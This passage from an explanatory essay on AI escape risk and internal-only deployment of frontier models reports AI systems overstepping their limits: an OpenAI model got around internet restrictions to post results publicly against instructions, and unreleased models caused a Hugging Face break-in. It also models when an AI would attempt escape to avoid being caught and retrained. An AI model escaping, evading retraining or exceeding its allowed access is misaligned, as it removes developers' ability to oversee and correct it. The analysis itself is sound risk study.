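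The companies drew different conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August, while Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place. But at the end of November, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models. A researcher quoted in another Fortune article (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The incidents led to changes but did not remove that pressure.

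A more careful AI might not give any warning. Suppose an AI would gain V from a successful escape and lose C from a failed one, because people would catch it and retrain it. If its chance of success is s, an attempt is worthwhile for it when s·V > (1 − s)·C, which is the same as

s > C/(V + C)

| Cost of failure compared with the gain from success | Chance of success at which the AI would try | Share of attempts that fail at that point |
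|---|---|---|
| One ninth as large | 10% | 90% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Nine times as large | 90% | 10% |

An AI with little to lose, perhaps because it expected its developers to replace it soon anyway, would try to spread early and usually fail, so people would probably get a warning. An AI that could safely wait would hold back until it was likely to succeed. But a real system might misjudge its chances. Developers also run many systems, so one reckless system could alert them to a fault that more careful ones shared.

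Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning would almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than the one they fear, which would make it easy to dismiss. But a failed outbreak of self-propagating AI would be directly relevant, because people could measure how fast copies really spread and how fast they are removed, which the experiments of 2026 could not show. It might also falsely reassure people. With a reproduction number of 0.9, one escaped copy leads to about ten copies in total, on average, before the line dies out. People might take that as proof that defences work, although a version only slightly better at spreading could push the number above 1.

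### Does it help to keep a model inside the company?

If release is the dangerous step, a company could avoid it by keeping its strongest models to itself. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others think companies should stop training new ones. Some insiders still think the problem can be fixed.

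Internal use has advantages. The company can switch the model off, and criminals cannot sign up to use it. The public could still benefit from the model's work. For example, OpenAI suggested in 2025 that it might release tools or technologies developed by an AI instead of the AI itself.

But a model can escape before it is released. Carlsmith's 2021 report covered this possibility under "unintentional deployment", and Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

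A smaller incident shows how hard it can be to recall something once it is public. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post the results of an experiment only on the company's internal chat. The experiment was part of a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the contest's instructions were to post results on a public website. The model got around the restrictions on its internet access and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating. The model had released only a useful idea, which did no apparent harm, but OpenAI could not recall it.

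Companies also tend to give internal models important work. In August 2026 Anthropic described Model 2, a model it had no plans to release. Staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, generating data and agentic work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model that does this kind of work already has influence outside a test environment. It might write software that the company depends on or produce data that trains its successors. It may also have easier access to its own weights than a model that serves customers. The closed models in Palisade's experiment could not reach their own weights, but an internal model with broad access might.

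Anthropic accepts the general point. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security.

Developers also learn less from staged release when they keep models internal, because rare faults take longer to appear with fewer users and outside researchers cannot look for them. A company could reduce the danger by running the model only in a sealed environment with no access to its code or other systems, but the model would then do much less useful work. Stopping training would remove the risk from that company's future models, though not from a competitor's.
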